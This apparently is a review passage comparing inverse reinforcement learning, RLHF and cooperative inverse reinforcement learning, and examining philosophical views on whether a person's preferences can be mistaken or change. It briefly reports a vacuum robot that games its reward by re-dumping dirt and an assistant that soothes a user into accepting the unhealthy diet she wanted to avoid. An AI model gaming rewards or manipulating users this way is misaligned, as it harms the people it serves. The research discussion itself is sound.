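# Learning from fallible people: human reward models compared with classical reward learning and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

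## How classical methods learn a reward from a person

Reward learning methods estimate what a person wants from her actions or choices, so that an AI system can pursue it for her. They grew out of reinforcement learning, in which a designer writes a numerical score for good outcomes and a program learns by trial and error to achieve a high score. Reward learning replaces the handwritten score with one estimated from human data. Its oldest form, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), dates from around 2000. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), proposed in 2016, treats the problem as a game in which the person and the AI system are on the same side. Both assume that the person has one correct reward function that doesn't change, and CIRL also assumes that she knows it exactly. Real people misjudge what they want, discover it by trying things, and change. Later models try to allow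 for this, which weakens some of the classical results.

### Rewards and policies

The common setting is the Markov decision process, a mathematical model of acting step by step under uncertainty. It has a set of states (ways the world can be), a set of actions, and a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier. The reward function assigns each state and action a number for how good it is. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 9 one step ahead and 8.1 two steps ahead.

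A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random. The best policy has the highest expected sum of discounted rewards. Q(s, a) is the sum an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows the best policy from then on.

Handwritten reward functions go wrong easily. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example of a vacuum robot that earns reward for cleaning up dirt. The robot's best policy is to keep dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again, which maximises its reward but isn't what the owner wants. Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, explained on the podcast TalkRL in 2022 that handwritten rewards fail because a reward function specifies the right behaviour for every circumstance that could arise, and no designer has checked them all.

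### Inferring a reward from behaviour

An inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) algorithm takes a record of someone's behaviour and searches for the reward function that explains it. Researchers usually fix a family of candidate functions, R(s, a; θ), in which the unknown reward parameter θ picks out one. For a commuter who cares about time and money, θ could be how much she would pay to save a minute.

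Behaviour is evidence about θ only under some assumption about how θ leads to behaviour. The early algorithms assumed that the person acts optimally for her reward function, a strong assumption that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call demonstration by expert. Even under this assumption, many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal (a reward of zero everywhere makes all behaviour optimal), so the algorithms found the reward functions that fitted the observed behaviour and chose among them by a rule of thumb.

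*Post mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, a researcher's retrospective, describes an earlier, naive plan for AI alignment, which was to run IRL on a huge record of human behaviour, such as the internet, to recover a reward function for human values, and then train an AI system to maximise it. People saw many problems with the plan even then.

An obvious one is that nobody acts optimally. Under the strict assumption, a single slip would rule out the true θ for good. Researchers therefore moved to noisy rationality, also known as Boltzmann rationality, under which a person chooses better options more often but not always:

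P(a | s, θ) ∝ exp(β × Q(s, a; θ))

The sign ∝ means "proportional to"; dividing by the sum over all available actions turns the right-hand side into probabilities. β sets how reliable the person is. At β = 0 she picks at random. As β grows without limit, she picks only the best actions, with equal chances among ties. If she chooses between coffee, worth 1 to her, and tea, worth 0, she takes coffee 73% of the time at β = 1 and 95% at β = 3.

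The AI system uses this formula in Bayes' rule to learn θ from the person's actions. It starts with a prior, which gives a probability for each candidate θ. After each action, it multiplies each candidate's probability by the chance of that action under that candidate, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. For example, if β = 1 and the system starts with a 50% probability that someone prefers coffee to tea, seeing them choose coffee once raises that probability to 73%, and seeing it a second time raises it to 88%.

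In this model, a person can choose the wrong action but can't be wrong about how good each action is, because the Q-values in the exponent are the correct ones for her θ. So a person who chooses coffee every morning because she wrongly thinks she prefers it produces the same evidence as a person who does prefer it.

Assuming a more rational person does not always help. Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, give an example in which a person and a robot have stacked two blocks, and the person wants one of two final shapes. The first shape needs the next block beside the stack. The second needs one block beside the stack and one on top, in either order. The person puts a block beside the stack. A perfectly rational person always does this if she wants the first shape, and does it half the time if she wants the second. A robot that gave the first shape probability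 b before the move therefore gives it probability 2b/(1 + b) afterwards. If b is 0.3, the new probability is 0.46, which is still under a half, so the robot completes the second shape. Whenever b is below one third, a person who wants the first shape has no move that would prevent this, however large a β the robot's designer assumes. Lazarski and Fisac call this an inference ceiling.

### Learning from comparisons

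People can often judge work that they could not easily produce. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training AI assistants, uses this ability by having annotators compare outputs instead of demonstrating the task. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes three steps. Developers first fine-tune a language model to follow instructions. They then train a second network, the reward model, on thousands of ranked comparisons to assign each output a score r. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring outputs more likely, while limiting how far the language model can move from where it started.

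The usual link between scores and choices is noisy rationality with a menu of two:

P(annotator prefers A to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Here the scale of r absorbs β. A one-point lead for A means annotators choose it 73% of the time, and training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' recorded choices likely. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Human preferences are now only part of the training signal. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) lists them alongside demonstrations, critiques, teacher models and verifiers (programs that check an answer).

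In this scheme, each output has a single correct score. If two annotators disagree, or one annotator changes her mind a week later, the difference counts as noise around that score.

### The CIRL game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two flaws in the plan of watching people, learning their reward and maximising it. The first, which is easy to fix, is that a robot that adopted the reward function of a person who likes coffee in the morning would try to get coffee for itself. Its fixed objective should instead be to maximise the person's reward, about which it starts out uncertain. The second flaw is standard IRL's expert assumption, which doesn't allow for teaching. Making a cup of coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone to make it. A person who knows that a learner is watching would explain the steps, show where the spare supplies are, and let the learner try.

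Their alternative is a game between a human and a robot (which stands for any AI system) who receive identical payoffs. Formally a CIRL game consists of:

- S, the set of world states;
- A^H and A^R, the actions open to the human and to the robot;
- T, the transition rule, which gives the probability of the next state from the current state and both players' actions;
- Θ, the set of possible reward parameters, "static" and "only observed by" the human;
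- R(s, a^H, a^R; θ), the reward function, the same for both players;
- P₀, the probability distribution that yields the first state and θ;
- γ, the discount factor.

Play begins with a random draw of the first state and θ from P₀. Only the human sees θ, but both the human and the robot know P₀ and so know how likely each θ was. At every step, both see the current state and choose an action. Both then collect the reward and see what the other did, and the world moves to its next state. Researchers also call this kind of game an assistance game.

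Most of the assumptions that later models dispute are in two phrases of the entry for Θ. "Static" means that θ is drawn once, before play starts, and is not changed by time, the human's experience or the robot's conduct. "Only observed by" the human means that she knows θ exactly from the start, without having to try anything, so she has nothing to learn about her own aims. Each phrase combines several assumptions that can fail separately.

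Because the human and the robot receive the same payoff, their objectives don't need separate terms for teaching or learning. The human gains when the robot understands θ, so she has a reason to teach. The robot's payoff depends on θ, so its best policy includes learning θ. Uncertainty about θ can also give a robot reason to accept being switched off, which is the subject of a smaller model called the off-switch game. The early analyses also assumed that both players see the whole state of the world, an assumption that *Observation Interference* (2024) aims to relax.

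### Why a belief about θ is enough

Games in which two partners hold different information are usually very hard to solve. Known algorithms for the general class that contains CIRL take doubly exponential time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that CIRL is easier, because the human has little information that the robot lacks.

The two-player game can be turned into a problem for one decision-maker, a coordinator who sees everything that both players see and issues instructions before each step. The coordinator tells the robot which action to take and gives the human a rule of the form "if your θ is this, do that". Because the coordinator never observes θ, its problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent cannot see the full state and works from a belief, a probability for each state it might be in. The hidden state here is just the world state together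 with θ, so there are |S| × |Θ| possibilities. In the general class it would also have to include each player's history of private observations.

So there is an optimal pair of policies that depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ. If two histories lead to the same state and belief, the best continuation is the same after both, so the robot doesn't need to remember which one happened.

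This simplification depends on θ being fixed and the human knowing it. If θ could change, the robot would need a model of how it changes before it could use its earlier beliefs about θ. If the human were unsure of θ, the robot would have to track her beliefs as well as θ itself, and those beliefs are also hidden and would change as she learned.

The result also applies to a team that has coordinated perfectly before the human sees θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that no one can program a real person to follow her part of such a plan.

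### Paperclips and staples

In their worked example, the human and the robot each move once. The human makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. At the start, every value of θ is equally likely.

The robot moves last and will learn nothing more, so its best action maximises reward for the average θ under its belief. Suppose the human makes two staples when θ is below 1/3, one of each item when it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and two paperclips when it is higher. If she makes two staples, the robot's belief spreads evenly over the values from 0 to 1/3, so it should act as if θ is their average, 1/6. Making 90 staples then gives an expected reward of 75, compared with 50 for the even mix and 15 for 90 paperclips.

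The thirds are only an assumption for illustration. A pure demonstrator, who takes the best immediate reward and ignores the robot, makes two staples whenever θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips whenever it is above. She makes one of each only at exactly 0.5. IRL is the robot's best reply to a person like that. But once the robot plays that reply, she can do better by abandoning pure demonstration. Take θ = 0.49, where she very slightly prefers staples:

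| She makes | Reward from her items | The robot then makes | Reward from its items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

She gives up 0.02 in reward on her own turn and gains 4.10 on the robot's. The switch increases total reward whenever 1 + 50 exceeds (2 + 90)(1 − θ), which means whenever θ is above 41/92, or about 0.446. By symmetry, making one of each stops being the best choice above 51/92, or about 0.554. In the optimal equilibrium, the human makes one of each for every θ between 41/92 and 51/92, and the robot correctly infers from the even mix that she cares about both about equally.

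Averaged over all values of θ, the improvement is small, from 69 to roughly 69.3, because most people in this world have a clear preference and lose nothing by showing it plainly. But one case of improvement is enough to prove the theorem that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw from the example, which is that in some games the best reply to an IRL learner is not to behave as IRL assumes. They conclude that designers should expect experienced users to break the expert assumption on purpose. A robot that doesn't allow for this will misread those users.

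### Instructive demonstrations

The same team tested the idea in simulation on a grid with areas of higher and lower reward. In the first half of each run, a simulated human steers while the robot watches. In the second half, the robot starts from a random square and steers alone. The reward is a weighted sum of either 3 or 10 map features. The robot infers the weights, θ, using a standard version of IRL that assumes the human is noisily rational.

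One simulated human was an expert demonstrator, who collected as much reward as possible. The other was an instructive demonstrator, who balanced collecting reward against keeping the features along its path close to those that the true θ would produce on average. In the illustrated case, the expert went straight to the highest peak and stayed there, so the robot learned little beyond that peak's location. The instructive human visited both areas of high reward, and the robot recovered a much better map of the reward.

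Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested both kinds of demonstration on the same 500 randomly sampled reward parameters for each number of features. Instructive demonstration did better on all three measures (p < 0.0001), including regret, the reward the robot lost by not knowing the true θ. The researchers also varied how rational the robot assumed the human to be, and regret was lowest at intermediate values. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from it, while one that expects perfection cannot distinguish between the many reward functions that share the same best path, a difficulty that Lazarski and Fisac later formalized.

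No people took part, so the experiment shows what a good teacher could achieve with this learner, but not whether anyone teaches that way. The instructive human also computes its lesson from the true θ, and a person who is wrong about her own θ could teach the wrong lesson just as skilfully.

### Assistance and two-stage reward learning

Unlike CIRL, RLHF and IRL first estimate a reward function and then maximise the estimate. Shah, lead author of a 2020 paper on the benefits of assistance over reward learning, explained on TalkRL that reward learning uses one module to work out what the person wants and another to act on its output. In assistance, a single policy does both, so a plan can include learning something later.

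Shah gives the example of a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice while she is at the office and out of reach. It does not know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry. The crust is the same for all three, so the sensible plan is to make the crust, ask Alice when she comes home, and then add the filling. A system that must finish learning before it acts cannot represent this plan. Shah names two further advantages of an assistant. It can limit its questions to those that bear on what it is likely to do, whereas a pure reward learner might ask Alice where she would hide if Martians landed, because the answer is part of her reward function. An assistant can also learn from what Alice is doing and help while she is still doing it, for instance by fetching the mixing bowl when she starts to gather ingredients.

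Two-stage reward learning is formally a special case of an assistance game, with a communication phase followed by an action phase. Shah also distinguishes how developers train a system from what the trained system does. Human feedback could in principle train a system that behaves as an assistant in the CIRL sense, so RLHF and assistance are not mutually exclusive.

On the person, the two approaches hardly differ. In Shah's account of assistance there is still one true θ, and the human knows it.

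### Solving assistance games

The drawback has been the amount of computation required. In the coordinator's version of the game, each instruction to the human is a rule that assigns an action to every possible θ, so the number of rules grows exponentially with the number of θs. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) uses a cooking task in which each player adds bread, meat, tomatoes or nothing at every step. With two possible recipes, there are 4² = 16 rules for the human and 4 actions for the robot, which makes 64 combinations. With ten recipes, there would be more than four million.

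Malik and colleagues observed that most of this is unnecessary. When the algorithm evaluates a plan for the robot, the plan already fixes how the robot would respond to each human action. Because the human knows θ, the algorithm can calculate her best action for each θ directly and ignore the other rules. It then searches over only the robot's 4 actions, however many recipes there are, and the answer is still optimal.

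Their method also doesn't require the human to be perfectly rational, as long as her choice probabilities depend on her Q-values, as they do when she is noisily rational. This makes the method more realistic, but only to a degree, because the Q-values are still those of someone who knows θ and foresees the robot's plan. The shortcut is valid because she has this full information.

Assistance games still cannot be solved exactly in general. Lazarski and Fisac identify a class of games that can be solved exactly with a single round of reasoning, provided the robot reads the person's actions as deliberate signals. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for games that the person and robot repeat many times.

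The largest practical demonstration is *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), in which an assistant helps someone build a house in the block-building game Minecraft without seeing the plan. There are more than 10^400 possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier experiments. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm failed, probably because most of its early guesses were wrong and it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero instead uses a neural network to predict the goal and the person's next moves, and a search procedure to plan with those predictions. In tests with a simulated builder, the assistant reduced the builder's actions from 245 to 179 and built about a quarter of the house.

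Laidlaw and colleagues needed a model of how people build in order to train their assistant. They recorded five people and scored eight models on how well each predicted those people's actions, which is a rare direct check on noisy rationality. A model that approximates Boltzmann rationality predicted worst by a wide margin. After three minutes it had finished 79% of the house, while the real builders had finished 25%. Models that imitated the recordings predicted far better, and the most useful assistants came from combining imitation with planning. The study covered only five people and one game, but the Boltzmann model's error was large.

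Real participants then rated the assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant that imitated an expert helper and 4.0 for a human expert. The imitating assistant corresponds only to the first stage of the RLHF pipeline. Laidlaw and colleagues did not run full RLHF, because single moves in Minecraft are hard to compare. They left training language models as assistance games to future work.

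*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) treats a conversation as an assistance game in which θ is the user's intent, written in ordinary language. Existing solvers cannot handle the space of all such intents, so a language model proposes a few and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. The system then estimates whether asking a question would improve the outcome enough to justify the user's effort in answering. On household planning tasks, it satisfied 56 to 59% of preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions as that model. General-purpose reasoning agents asked fewer questions as they put more effort into reasoning.

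It is unclear how well the theory applies to ordinary speech. CIRL's guarantees concern a precisely defined learning problem, and *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that someone has to verify how free-form input maps onto it. These newer experiments also ensure by design that the human knows θ. The builders whose play trained AssistanceZero saw the finished house as a transparent blueprint on their screens, and the users in the conversation study were language models with the correct intent written into their prompts.

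## What it means to call a person's reward infallible and unchanging

The builders who trained AssistanceZero could check their work against a blueprint on the screen. Classical models treat people as if they knew their reward parameter θ just as reliably and it never changed. This involves five separate claims. To state them, let θ_t be a person's reward parameter at time t, and let θ̂_t be her own estimate of it, which she acts on.

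- Self-knowledge: her estimate is always correct, so θ̂_t = θ_t at every time t.
- Stability: θ_t = θ_0 at every time t, whatever happens to her and whatever the AI system does.
- Good action: given her estimate and her beliefs, she picks the action with the highest Q-value. In a weaker version, she picks better actions more often.
- True beliefs: the state she thinks she is in is the real one, and she predicts the results of actions with the real transition rule.
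- Finality: there is no further standard, θ*, by which θ_t could be mistaken. Whatever θ_t is, it is correct.

A person who presses the coffee button on an office drinks machine may be making a mistake. If she would like tea better but has never noticed, she has made an error of self-knowledge. If she wants tea but presses coffee out of habit, that is an error of action, and if she presses it because she wrongly thinks the tea has run out, that is an error of belief. If she preferred coffee last year and prefers tea now, her preference has changed, and a machine that stores her usual order will make the wrong drink. Finality concerns a case in which she wants coffee, knows that she wants it, and knows that it will keep her awake. If finality holds, a friend who says that she wants the wrong drink can't be right.

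### Which claims each method relies on

| Claim | IRL | RLHF | CIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-knowledge | Yes: she acts on the Q-values of the true θ | Yes: her choices vary around the correct score | Yes, by definition: she observes θ |
| Stability | Yes: one θ explains the whole record | Yes: each output has one score | Yes, by definition: θ is static |
| Good action | Perfect in early versions, noisy in later ones | Noisy | Perfect in the original, noisy in the version by Malik and colleagues |
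| True beliefs | Usually: the Q-values use the real transition rule | Tacitly: she understands what she is comparing | Yes: she sees the state and knows how the world works |
| Finality | Tacitly: the AI system's target is θ | Tacitly: the target is the score behind her choices | Tacitly: both players' payoff is her reward under θ |

"Tacitly" means that the method has no variable for what could go wrong. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), for example, distinguishes a true reward function, r*, from the proxy that developers infer from people's choices. The AI system can therefore be wrong about r*, but the model can't represent a designer who is also wrong about it, because r* expresses the designer's preferences.

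The accuracy of an annotator's beliefs matters in RLHF, even though the method doesn't explicitly model them. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) illustrates this with two routes for a car, the quicker of which runs near a cliff. An annotator who prefers the quick route may be assuming that the trained car can drive it safely. If it can't, the slow route would have been the better choice.

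These assumptions are still common. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) reports that reward learning from human feedback typically treats the teacher as optimal or noisily optimal. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) finds that current methods of fine-tuning language models treat preferences as static and the same for everyone. Researchers have built richer models of human imperfection, but mostly by relaxing the assumption that people act well. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) reviews several models that infer how a person falls short or that learn from people who are uncertain, and notes that all of them keep the person's policy fixed over time.

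CIRL assumes that the human "knows" θ, but she only has to act on it, much as a native speaker follows rules of grammar that she couldn't write down. Malik and colleagues want the robot to infer what people want internally but can't perfectly put into words, and the human in their cooking task has no way to tell the robot which recipe she has in mind. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues likewise cite King Midas as a warning that people misstate their objectives. The human doesn't have to act perfectly either, since the algorithm from Malik and colleagues also works with a noisily rational human. CIRL therefore allows for people who are clumsy or inarticulate, but it is open to the objection that the Q-values guiding the human might themselves come from the wrong θ.

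### Can a want be mistaken?

The plausibility of self-knowledge depends on what θ stands for. If θ is whatever the person wants at the moment, self-knowledge is easy to defend, because she has nothing to be wrong about. But then an AI system that serves θ may serve a want that harms her. If θ is what would really be good for her, finality is easy to defend, because θ can't be mistaken, but it is no longer obvious that she knows θ. CIRL's definition fits either reading.

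Some economists and philosophers treat a person's present wants as final, or nearly so. *Desire-fulfillment theory*, a chapter in a philosophy handbook, quotes the economist John Harsanyi's principle that in judging what is good for someone, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences". *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) criticises a related view in AI research, which it labels preferentist, that we should make AI systems safe and faithful to our values by aligning them with human preferences.

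The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry gives the counterexample of a boy whose mother forbids him to go to a nightclub. He holds a gun to his own head and wants to pull the trigger to get back at her. He may know exactly what he wants at that moment, but he would be better off putting the gun down. Adding up satisfied wants over a whole life doesn't solve the problem. Derek Parfit imagined a free and plentiful drug that gives no pleasure but makes the user strongly want it every morning and suffer severely without it. Someone who takes it will satisfy thousands of strong desires, yet she seems to have no reason to start.

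Calling such wants mistaken requires a standard other than the want itself. One candidate is the reward the person would later experience, so that she was wrong to want the coffee if she wouldn't enjoy it. This is the easiest standard to put into a model, because experience then supplies evidence about θ*. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019), for instance, models a person who learns her rewards by trying the options. But people also want things other than experiences. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that would give you any experience you liked, such as writing a great novel, and make you believe it was real. Someone who wants to write a great novel doesn't get what she wants from the machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia warns against treating this as a quick refutation of hedonism, since hedonists can question the intuition behind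 it, but the example does show that a person can have good experiences without getting what she wants.

Another difficulty is that an AI system might influence the person's later experience. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that soothes a user's worries about her health until she is content with the unhealthy diet she had asked it to help her avoid. Judging the assistant by her later experience would count this as a success.

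Another candidate is what the person would prefer if she were informed. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is an orphan who began training as a monk at a very early age. He could leave to become a cook or a gardener, but he stays because he has no conception of either life. His life might have gone better outside, and he might have left if he had understood the alternatives. His preference for the monastery is sincere but can still be mistaken.

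Being informed may require more than facts, though. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences can't be valued in advance. *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory I* (2014) explains that decision theory's advice to choose the most valuable action is of no use to someone who can't tell how much she would value one of the outcomes. Perhaps no description of gardening would be enough for the monk. It is also hard to say how much correction to allow. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* describes how a philosopher who starts by excluding mistaken desires finds it hard to stop short of the desires of an ideal observer. Such an observer may want things that mean nothing to the actual person.

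Philosophers disagree about some choices even when the person choosing is fully informed. John Rawls imagined a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and chooses to spend her life counting the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Some philosophers will say this is the best life for her if she really is informed and isn't suffering from some neurosis, but others can't believe it.

The remaining candidate is the set of values a person would build up by reflecting on her conflicting wants and on which of them she endorses. All three standards can disagree about the same person. The monk might enjoy gardening more than prayer, know this, and still prefer prayer because he thinks a life of service matters more than enjoyment. On further reflection he might decide that he thinks so only because of how the monks raised him. Gardening would then rank higher by the experience standard and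 prayer by the informed-preference standard, while the ranking by the reflection standard would depend on where his reflection ended.

### Armstrong's case for constructing the reward

The standard of reflection leaves open whether θ* exists before anyone has reflected. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, thinks it doesn't. In *Biased reward-learning in CIRL*, Armstrong objects that CIRL falsely assumes that the human knows her own values and that she is either perfectly rational or noisily rational in one specific way. Armstrong proposes instead that a person has a collection of partial models, with clear preferences within each, and that someone has to construct a "true" reward from them.

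Armstrong illustrates the difference with a short conversation. An AI asks a person what she really wants, and she says money. It asks whether she is sure, and she says yes. If the AI assumes she knows her whole reward function, it starts maximising money. If it instead treats her answer as a simplification that works in ordinary situations, it asks about unusual ones, such as whether she would want a lot of money if she couldn't buy anything with it and everyone despised her. Her answers may still not add up to a good account of her values, but the AI will have looked beyond her first answer.

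The example is slightly unfair to CIRL, because a well-designed CIRL robot could allow for the fact that "money" is a vague word and that people answer briefly. But it would assume that she has the full answer in mind and has shortened it. If she has never considered the strange cases, there is no full answer for the robot to recover, however carefully it interprets her words.

In 2019 Armstrong published a research agenda for constructing a utility function from a person's preferences. The Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) presents it as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning in which the AI does most of the inferring and people supply the assumptions and the procedure. The agenda starts from partial preferences, which compare two situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich rather than poor.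 The AI would find these in a person's mental models, group similar ones, extend them to unfamiliar situations, and combine them into a single utility function for that person around a given time. Preferences about preferences, such as a wish to have a simple moral system, could change the weights of the others.

The procedure would also correct some errors of belief. If a man wants to date someone because he thinks it would make him happy and respected, the AI should count happiness and respect among his preferences. If he is deluded about what the relationship would bring, the AI would steer him away from it.

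It is unclear how to extend a person's preferences. Someone who values happy experiences may not know which physical systems have experiences, so her preference doesn't yet apply to many possible worlds. Armstrong conceded that standard machine learning isn't adequate for this. The result also can't be checked against anything. If people have no complete preferences before the synthesis, two reasonable procedures could produce different utility functions, and neither would be wrong. Armstrong's defence is that a rough synthesis can still avoid disasters. Suppose an AI proposed to end all meaningful human contact because contact is sometimes painful. That plainly conflicts with most people's partial preferences, and a capable AI could recognise the conflict.

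That is a good reason to expect agreement about extreme cases, but a weaker one for ordinary choices, where the partial preferences conflict and the outcome depends on their weights. The order in which someone meets the questions may also matter. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people construct preferences through interaction rather than just revealing them. If so, an AI that helps someone work out what she wants is also helping to decide it.

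### Reward signals as evidence

John Wentworth and David Lorell, who also work on AI alignment, think that people do discover things about their own values. They start from ordinary remarks. Someone might say that she thought she wanted a thing until she tried it and found it disappointing, which means that she had a false belief about her values. But if people learn about their values, they must have some evidence, and facts about the world don't by themselves establish what anyone ought to want. Wentworth and Lorell propose that the evidence is the brain's own reward signals, such as pleasure and disgust. A person uses these signals to estimate her values, which are separate from the signals, much as she uses her eyesight to estimate where the furniture is.

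Their example is escamoles, a Mexican dish. A person tries it, enjoys it, and comes to think it is good. She then learns that escamoles are ant larvae, feels disgusted, and lowers her estimate of how good the dish is. Someone else tells her it is healthy, and she raises her estimate again without feeling any new pleasure, because she already believes that she values health. Finally, she reflects that her disgust came from an automatic aversion to putting insects in her mouth, so she partly reverses the earlier reduction.

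The last step is standard probability theory. Suppose she starts with a 20% probability that eating insects is against her values and, independently, a 50% probability that she has an automatic aversion, and that either would make her feel disgust. She then had a 60% chance of feeling disgust, and feeling it raises the probability that eating insects is against her values from 20% to 33%. Once she is certain that she has the automatic aversion, the disgust is no longer evidence about her values, and the probability returns to 20%.

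In *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, Wentworth and Lorell compare a person's values to an object that exists only in a computer-generated video. A viewer can still discover a scratch on the object and predict that it will be there later, because a single consistent object is the simplest explanation of the images. Similarly, a person's values are whatever consistent valuation best summarises her reward signals. They acknowledge that this is partly an empirical assumption. If no consistent valuation summarises the signals well, she has no values to be right or wrong about.

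One of several objections from readers described a sadist who feels good whenever he hurts someone but doesn't endorse hurting people and avoids it. Intuitively, his reluctance reflects his values and his pleasure doesn't, even though the pleasure is the reward signal. The reply was that he can treat his pleasure the way the diner treats her disgust. If he is sure that he has a built-in sadistic response, the pleasure is weak evidence that he values causing pain.

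This works only if he can already tell which responses are built in and which express his values. Every reward signal has some physical cause, and knowing the cause of a parent's joy doesn't usually make her doubt that she values her child. Wentworth's *Human Values ≠ Goodness*, published in November 2025, describes values as roughly what feels "yummy" to imagine. A commenter raised a harder case, asking about someone who loves torturing animals and refrains only because society taught him that it is wrong. Wentworth answered that this person would still have practical reasons to refrain, such as keeping his friends, and that if nearly all humans enjoyed torturing animals, then by their own values they should do it. So in his account, the pattern in a person's reward signals is still final. She can be wrong about what the pattern is, but nothing can show the pattern itself to be mistaken.

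Another reader asked what happens if someone alters the signals. Suppose a person loses all her reward signals and receives a device for programming new ones. She would probably recreate her old tastes, but then she would be using her values to set her signals, so the signals could hardly be independent evidence about her values. The reply compared the brain to a messaging service that has lost its main database. Engineers might restore the database from temporary copies, and it would still normally be the authoritative record. Likewise, she can restore her signals from remembered estimates of her values.

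The comparison shows how she could recover, but it gives no reason to restore the old signals except that her remembered values favour them. Wentworth and Lorell accept that a mind that had never had values or rewards would have no reason to choose one setting over another. More ordinary influences raise the same problem. One commenter pointed out that the same child may come to feel rewarded by dutiful work if their peers admire hard work, or by solving puzzles if their parents love them. In the later discussion, Wentworth accepted that an idea from outside becomes part of a person's actual values once it triggers the feelings directly. He took the same view of heroin, which he said can overwrite values, although the earlier post had treated a drug rush as a fault in the signal. Perhaps a lasting addiction changes a person's values while a single rush is only a fault, but the theory doesn't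 define the boundary between them.

### Error and change

Suppose someone goes to a weekly pottery class for two years and then gives it up. She might have realised that she never liked it and had kept going because she thought of herself as a creative person. Or she might have liked it for two years and then stopped. In the first case, θ_t stayed the same and her estimate θ̂_t moved towards it, so she corrected an error of self-knowledge. In the second, θ_t changed and her estimate changed with it, which is preference change.

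The two stories describe the same attendance record but differ on whether she ever liked pottery. Suppose she went to 100 classes and would otherwise have spent those evenings on something worth 0. If she never liked pottery, each class might have been worth −1 while she believed it was worth 2, and she lost 100 over the two years. If she liked it until the end, each class was worth 2, and she gained 200. An adviser who talked her into quitting after four classes would have spared her a loss of 96 in the first case and deprived her of 192 in the second.

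A third explanation is that she was wrong about the world. Meaning Labs gives the example of someone who makes coffee only to please her boss. If she finds out the boss doesn't care, she will stop, although her reward function and her knowledge of it haven't changed. The potter, too, might have gone only to keep a friend company, and then learned that the friend would rather go alone.

Wentworth and Lorell distinguish an error about one's values from a change in them by whether the reward signals themselves changed. Ageing and pregnancy alter the signals over long periods, so they count as changes in values. Their example of an error is someone who thinks she values power, gets the chance to gain it by stepping on other people, and finds the idea more unpleasant than she expected. If she would have felt the same at any earlier point, her values haven't changed.

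Whether a person's reward has changed can depend on how broadly one describes it. A commenter gave the example of rats that find salt unpleasant until they are starved of it, and then find it rewarding. One could say that the rats started to value salt, but the commenter preferred to say that they had always valued keeping their bodies in balance. Wentworth and Lorell's test is which description summarises the signals better. Similarly, if the potter loses interest in every craft once she has mastered it, perhaps she has always liked learning new crafts and her reward function never changed. In a Markov decision process, the state would include how much pottery she had already learned, and a fixed reward function could assign a high reward to her first class and a low one to her hundredth.

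Any preference change can be rewritten this way by adding enough to the state, if necessary θ_t itself. Carroll and colleagues point out that this doesn't settle which self's evaluation should count when a person's earlier and later selves disagree about the same event. They also use θ for a person's whole cognitive state, including her beliefs and emotions as well as her preferences. So in their model, θ changes when the potter stops liking pottery, and it can also change when she discovers that she never liked it.

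## When people act against their own preferences

People often know what they want and still fail to do it. Someone who badly wants to finish a paper may spend a week watching television. Suppose her reward parameter θ is fixed, she knows it, and she understands her situation, so the only classical assumption she violates is that people act well on their preferences. An AI system that watches her must then use a single record of her behaviour to infer both what she wants and how her preferences lead to her actions.

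Noisy rationality partly addresses this problem by allowing for random mistakes. But many human errors are systematic, meaning people err in the same direction every time. For example, people put off tedious work and give too much weight to losses.

### Splitting behaviour into a reward and a planner

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) call the link between a person's reward and her behaviour a planner. A planner p takes a reward function R and returns a policy, p(R). The planner contains all her reasoning, including her biases. A pair (p, R) is compatible with her behaviour if p(R) is the policy she follows.

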